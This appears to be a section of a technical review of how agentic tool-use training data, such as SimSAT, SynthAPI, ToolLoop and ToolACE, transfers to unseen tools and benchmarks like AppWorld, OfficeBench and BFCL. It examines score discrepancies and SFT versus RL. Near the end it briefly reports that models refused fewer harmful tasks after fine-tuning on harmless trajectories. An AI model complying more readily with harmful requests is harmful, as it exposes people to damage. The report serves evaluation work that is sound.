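When a laboratory releases the weights of a base model, the version from before post-training, outsiders can also investigate how agentic its training was by testing it as an agent. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They give the base model a task and the first three steps of another model's attempt, written as a plain log. The base model continues the log, and a harness runs its commands.

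Six base models solved between 7.1% and 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified using the SWE-agent harness. Qwen3-30B solved 7.4%, and the newer Qwen3.5-35B solved 34.2%. GLM-4.5, whose base model is much larger than either, solved 16.0%. The jump between the two Qwen generations suggests that the newer one saw more agent data or related material early in training, but better general data could also have contributed.

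Qin, Huang and colleagues also tested checkpoints of their own model, whose training data they knew. Before the model had seen any trajectories, 97.1% of its tool calls were valid and it solved 10.2% of the tasks, so correctly formatted calls don't prove that a model was trained on trajectories. After the next stage, which introduced trajectories, it solved 27.3% and edited code and ran tests more often. But that stage also extended the context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

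The size of an agent dataset doesn't measure its effect on the model either. If Kimi K2's pipeline produced 50,000 examples of 17,000 tokens each, the length of Upstage's multi-turn samples, they would total 0.85 billion tokens, about 1/18,000 of the 15.5 trillion used in pretraining. Yet they could strongly affect how the model acts, because they come late in training and show it what to do with tools. The token count also leaves out RL, where the model generates its own attempts.

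Even published figures can be hard to interpret. Upstage reports using 850 billion tokens of reasoning data in mid-training, which it lists as 64% of the total. But the other two categories add up to 305 billion tokens, so the reasoning share should be about 74%. All three published percentages would fit if the reasoning data had about 550 billion tokens. The discrepancy may have a simple explanation, such as a typing error or a different way of counting, but the report doesn't provide one.

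An open release allows more direct tests. Researchers can compare a K2-Horizon checkpoint from before mid-training with the next one, or run the published pipelines and inspect what they produce. But *K2-Horizon* introduces agent trajectories at the same point where it extends the context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, as Qin, Huang and colleagues did, so comparing the published checkpoints would not separate the two effects. To measure the effect of the trajectories, researchers would have to repeat the stage without them, and that stage used most of K2-Horizon's roughly 1.9 trillion mid-training tokens.

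## How well the training transfers to unseen tools

A student model can score higher on a benchmark without becoming much better at using tools. It may have learned the benchmark's answer format, or how the benchmark's software handles logins and long lists. Suppose a student has trained on thousands of requests like Mara's and is then given a library's tools, which include `withdraw_reservation`. If the library's specifications follow the shop's conventions, the student only has to apply a familiar routine to a new name. A benchmark can test no more than this even if all its tools are new. The test is harder if the library expects Python code instead of JSON, splits long lists into pages differently, or reports errors in its own way.

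### Five earlier datasets on AppWorld and OfficeBench

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same seven Qwen models on five earlier datasets and on their own SimSAT data. They tested the fine-tuned models on AppWorld and OfficeBench, whose applications don't appear in SimSAT. In the table, a loss is a score below the model's score before training. OfficeBench has 14 results because they ran two tests on each model.

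| Training data | Losses on AppWorld, normal (of 7) | Losses on OfficeBench (of 14) | Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld, normal | Qwen3.5-9B, OfficeBench, two applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.2% | 68.6% |
| ToolAlpaca | 5 | 14 | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| ToolACE | 3 | 14 | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Nemotron | 1 | 7 | 31.9% | 73.8% |
| Simia | 5 | 7 | 1.6% | 71.6% |
| SynthAgent | 6 | 10 | 14.7% | 70.3% |
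| SimSAT | 0 | 0 | 74.5% | 79.2% |

SimSAT raised every score. The largest gain was 50 points, when Qwen3.5-9B went from 15.4% to 65.4% on AppWorld's challenge tasks.

Training on ToolAlpaca lowered the scores of five of the seven models on AppWorld's normal tasks. The other two are the smallest models, and their scores had almost no room to fall because they were 0.0% and 0.1% before training. Training on ToolAlpaca or ToolACE lowered normal-task scores in eight cases, but three of these drops were smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the untrained model. On the challenge tasks, ToolAlpaca lowered the scores of only three models.

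The losses on OfficeBench are much harder to dismiss. ToolAlpaca and ToolACE lowered all 14 scores there, often by 30 points or more.

Dataset size doesn't explain SimSAT's lead, because the Nemotron data has about eleven times as many tokens. The choice of teacher probably explains only some of it. When Lee and colleagues replaced GLM-5.1 with the weaker GLM-4.7 as the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B still reached 68.2% on the normal tasks, more than twice its score with Nemotron. But GLM-4.7 is much newer than the ChatGPT model behind ToolAlpaca, so older teachers may still have made the oldest datasets less effective.

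### How closely SimSAT resembles its tests

SimSAT's applications are new, but they follow AppWorld's conventions closely. The model that wrote the specifications received six APIs from one AppWorld application as examples, and another model then converted every specification into AppWorld's format. As in AppWorld, each application has a login that returns an access token, which later calls must include. The trajectories also use both benchmarks' output formats.

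A SimSAT student has therefore already learned how to log in to AppWorld and how to format its actions before it is tested there. This is useful, and a company could reasonably generate training data in the format of its own software. But because of this overlap, the comparison partly measures how well each dataset matches the tests.

Simia's released data uses OfficeBench's own tools, and its results show how much a match between training and test tools could matter. After training on this data, Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6% on OfficeBench's two-application tasks but only 1.6% on AppWorld's normal tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that Simia covers too few applications. But when they varied the number of domains in SimSAT data, just three were enough for large gains, so it would be surprising if narrow coverage alone explained the low AppWorld score. The model may instead have kept writing OfficeBench's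 JSON actions where AppWorld expects Python, but they don't report a test of this.

Their explanation for SynthAgent's results, its cache of stored responses, is also doubtful. After training on data from their own stateless simulator, Qwen3.5-9B scored 58.7% on AppWorld's normal tasks, compared with 14.7% for SynthAgent, so poor tracking of state is unlikely to be the main reason for SynthAgent's low score.

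### Untrained scores from different set-ups

Szot and colleagues, who built SynthAPI, report similar losses from training on Nemotron-Agentic, NVIDIA's dataset of 335,000 simulated trajectories. In their comparison, the student trained on it scored lower than the untrained model in five of eight settings.

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B, before → after | Qwen3.5-9B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, challenge | 14.7% → 17.5% | 26.4% → 20.8% |
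| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4% → 54.4% | 71.8% → 67.7% |
| BFCL multi-turn | 27.3% → 15.9% | 39.3% → 39.7% |
| New SynthAPI apps | 0.3% → 1.0% | 1.5% → 0.5% |

This is not an independent confirmation, because both groups work at Apple, the two papers share three authors, and each reports the best overall results for its own data. Szot and colleagues also ran every benchmark through SynthAPI's interface, with the prompt from SynthAPI's training data. Their own student models had been trained with both, while the Nemotron-Agentic student models had not.

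In the AppWorld row, the scores after training match those of Lee and colleagues to the decimal, so they almost certainly come from that paper, but the scores before training come from SynthAPI's set-up. The untrained 9B model scored 15.4% in Lee and colleagues' set-up. Measured against that score, its apparent loss becomes a gain, which leaves four losses out of eight. One of those four, on the new SynthAPI apps, is about one task in a hundred.

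The mismatch is largest on AppWorld's normal tasks, where the untrained 4B model scored 27.8% in Lee and colleagues' set-up and 47.5% in SynthAPI's. Szot and colleagues list the 47.5% alongside the scores of student models trained and tested in Lee and colleagues' set-up.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Score | Change from 27.8% | Apparent change from 47.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca | 25.7% | −2.1 | −21.8 |
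| ToolACE | 20.2% | −7.6 | −27.3 |
| Nemotron | 26.0% | −1.8 | −21.5 |
| SimSAT | 66.8% | +39.0 | +19.3 |

Their table therefore greatly overstates the losses and understates SimSAT's gain. SynthAPI's lead over SimSAT may also be partly due to the set-up. On the challenge tasks, the 9B student trained on all of SynthAPI's data scored 77.0%, up from 26.4%, while SimSAT's scored 65.4%, up from 15.4%. The gains were almost the same, at 50.6 and 50.0 points.

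Papers often report different scores for the same untrained model. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 15.4% in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, 18.0% in the GEM paper, 28.9% in the EnvScaler paper and 41.3% in the EnvFactory paper. EnvScaler's fine-tuning data raised the model from 28.9% to 37.0%, which is still below EnvFactory's score for the untrained model. Comparing a trained model with its untrained version therefore makes sense only if the same people tested both in the same way.

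### Overlap with BFCL

A student can also do well on a benchmark because it has already trained on the benchmark's tools. BFCL's functions are public, and pipelines can use them as raw material. If a training set includes one of these functions, the student may learn which requests it suits, or how to format a date for it, and then be tested on the same function, even if the questions are new.

Zeng and colleagues checked transfer to unseen tools for ToolLoop, which took its functions from ToolLLM's collection and from BFCL itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 11,000 examples and another copy on data that excluded functions overlapping with BFCL's test. They evaluated both on BFCL's single-turn tests.

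| Training of Qwen3-4B | Examples | BFCL single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.14% |
| APIGen | 60,000 | 83.11% |
| ToolMind, another synthetic dataset | 55,000 | 83.53% |
| ToolLoop without overlapping functions | 10,000 | 86.07% |
| ToolLoop | 11,000 | 86.40% |

Removing the shared functions reduced the gain by only 0.33 points, leaving 92% of it. The smaller training set could explain even that reduction.

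The check covers only the functions themselves. ToolLoop's four types of example match BFCL's four single-turn categories: one function, a choice of functions, parallel calls to one function, and parallel calls to several. The student also learned to answer in a format that suits the test. Zeng and colleagues did not remove either advantage, and their check doesn't cover multi-turn tasks.

ACEBench is a better test of transfer than BFCL because ToolLoop took no functions from it. ToolLoop raised the overall ACEBench score from 64.9% to 72.1%, compared with 67.0% for APIGen and 70.2% for ToolMind. This gain was larger than ToolLoop's gain on BFCL. So ToolLoop's student learned something beyond BFCL's functions, although much of ACEBench, like BFCL, consists of short function-calling tasks.

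### Tests further from the training data

SynthAPI's results suggest that students' gains depend a lot on how closely a test resembles the training data, so the skill they learn is probably not fully general. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B before and after training on the full dataset. The last column gives the share of its failures that training removed, because a model that starts at 72% has less room to improve than one that starts at 2%.

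| Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SynthAPI apps | 1.5% | 64.0% | 63% |
| AppWorld, normal | 45.4% | 83.3% | 69% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 26.4% | 77.0% | 69% |
| BFCL multi-turn | 39.3% | 53.6% | 24% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8% | 76.8% | 18% |

Training removed about two thirds of the failures on new apps from the same pipeline and on AppWorld, whose interaction style SynthAPI imitates. It removed a quarter or less on the other two test sets. This may be because they differ more from the training data. Another possible reason is that some BFCL tasks lack a needed parameter or function, whereas SynthAPI's instructions never need clarification.

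It is also odd that the untrained model scored only 1.5% on the new SynthAPI apps when it solved 45.4% of AppWorld's normal tasks through the same interface. The new tasks may be harder. They may also have requirements specific to the pipeline, such as what its verifiers accept. The student trained only on attempts that those verifiers had passed, so some of its 62-point gain could come from learning these requirements.

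Still, the training must have taught more than format. Every SynthAPI task stays within one app, yet the student improved greatly on AppWorld, where many tasks require carrying information between apps.

Yuan and colleagues looked more directly at what Davinci-Tool's students had learned by comparing their attempts before and after fine-tuning, using only tasks that they first failed and then solved. On τ²-bench, the trained model made far fewer calls that returned errors. On BFCL, it completed more of the expected calls and more often used earlier results as arguments, as an agent does when it passes Mara's order number to `cancel_order`. On MCP-Atlas, searches without results and malformed final answers disappeared. Fixing malformed answers may be mostly a matter of format, but using one result in the next call is a skill that applies to almost any set of tools. The comparison somewhat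 exaggerates the change, because such faults are most likely to have disappeared on tasks that went from failure to success.

MCP-Atlas is also the closest of these tests to real use, because its tools run on real servers. On the 89 tasks that need no outside access keys, Davinci-Tool's data helped far more than TOUCAN's, even though TOUCAN's trajectories also come from real servers. However, TOUCAN reports that models trained on its data outperform others of similar size on MCP-Universe, which has 231 tasks on 11 real servers.

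However, both benchmarks use prepared tasks rather than real users' requests, even when the servers are real, and τ²-bench also simulates the customer. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with human participants than with most simulated users, so a student's τ²-bench score may overstate its success rate with real customers.

### Tested and untested causes of the losses

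Lee and colleagues say that ToolAlpaca and ToolACE may have lowered scores because their tools mostly read data, while AppWorld's tasks also change it. They suggest that the Nemotron data helped little because its scenarios are too simple. Its general-purpose trajectories average five steps, compared with 45 calls for a typical AppWorld task. Both explanations are plausible, but unlike three other possible causes, neither has a controlled test behind it. The table shows scores before and after training.

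| Possible cause | Data used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty examples | ToolLoop's examples without the feedback that repairs them | BFCL single-turn fell from 82.1% to 80.0% |
| Missing reasoning | SimSAT with the agent's reasoning removed | Qwen3.5-9B fell from 68.6% to 65.2% on OfficeBench's two-application tasks but rose from 25.2% to 56.1% on AppWorld's normal tasks |
| Inconsistent tool results | SimSAT with the stateless simulator | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B fell by 5 and 8 points on the same OfficeBench tasks, but every model rose on AppWorld |

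All three kinds of data matched the test's format, so a format mismatch can't be the only way training does harm. On OfficeBench, training on the data with reasoning raised the score to 79.2%. Removing the reasoning from the same data erased the whole gain and left the score lower than before training, though by less than the usual difference between runs.

These tests show what can hurt a student's performance, but not what went wrong with the five earlier datasets. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature of those datasets at a time, for example by adding reasoning to ToolACE or converting its calls to OfficeBench's format.

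Format still seems the most likely explanation for the largest losses. Training on ToolAlpaca reduced Qwen3.5-9B's score from 46.4% to 0.2% on OfficeBench's three-application tasks but barely changed its AppWorld score. Both benchmarks require the agent to change data, so a lack of practice at this should have lowered both scores. RL on Firefly's read-only tasks also raised a student model's score on τ²-bench's retail tasks, which is evidence against read-only data being harmful in itself.

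### Losses in other abilities

Training can also improve one kind of tool use at the expense of another. Training on TOUCAN raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall BFCL score from 55.1% to 58.3%, mostly through better multi-turn results, but its score on the standard single-turn tests fell from 84.2% to 78.5%. The 14B and 32B models improved on both, so smaller models may be more likely to lose accuracy on simple calls when trained on multi-turn conversations.

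The 7B model also fell from 72.2% to 66.7% on a test of whether it calls a tool when a suitable one is available. All scores on that test are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that the test has only 18 cases and that the model got one fewer right.

One ACEBench category requires the agent to take a user's profile into account. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, training on any of the three datasets lowered Qwen3-4B's score in this category, from 64% to 60% with ToolLoop and to 54% with either APIGen or ToolMind. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on tool-call examples that contain no personal preferences makes a model pay less attention to them. For instance, a model might become better at finding a flight but worse at remembering that the customer always wants an aisle seat. If the category has 50 tasks, as the even percentages suggest, the drops amount to two to five tasks.

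All these tests involve tools, so they don't measure whether a student model has become worse at writing, mathematics or ordinary conversation. That matters if a company wants one model for everything. In safety tests by Hahm, Min and colleagues, most of the models refused fewer harmful tasks after training on harmless trajectories, which suggests that developers should check more widely.

### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

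All the losses described above followed supervised fine-tuning. RL might cause fewer of them, because a student that learns from its own attempts instead of a teacher's text could keep more of its original behavior. To test this, researchers would have to train the same student on the same tasks with each method and compare the results on unfamiliar tools.

Results with SynthAgent's data show why such a test is needed. SynthAgent reports large gains on τ²-bench from training Qwen3-8B with RL. When Lee and colleagues used the data for SFT instead, the same model's score on AppWorld's normal tasks fell from 20.2% to 2.8%. Either the training method or the benchmark may explain the difference.

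EnvFactory comes closer to a controlled comparison. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-4B scored about 7 points higher after SFT and RL than after RL alone. This measures the effect of an SFT cold start before RL, but doesn't compare RL with SFT. Davinci-Tool doesn't compare them either, because its extra training after SFT used preference pairs instead of full RL.

Szot and colleagues compared SynthAPI with EnvFactory and EnvScaler on the same benchmark. SFT on SynthAPI's full dataset brought Qwen3-4B to 50.5%, 2.0 points above EnvFactory, and Qwen3-8B to 55.6%, 3.7 points above EnvScaler. EnvFactory and EnvScaler had combined SFT with RL on much smaller datasets. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that so many differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of the data.

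A fair comparison of SFT and RL also requires choosing whether to match the number of tasks or the amount of computation. With one recorded trajectory per task, SFT processes each task once per epoch, while GRPO might need 16 new attempts at it, so RL would use far more computation on the same number of tasks or train on far fewer tasks with the same computation. SynthAPI would be well suited to testing both versions, because its training tasks have a verifier for RL as well as a successful trajectory for SFT. Szot and colleagues considered RL too computationally demanding to repeat for every data mixture they studied, but this comparison would need only a few training runs.
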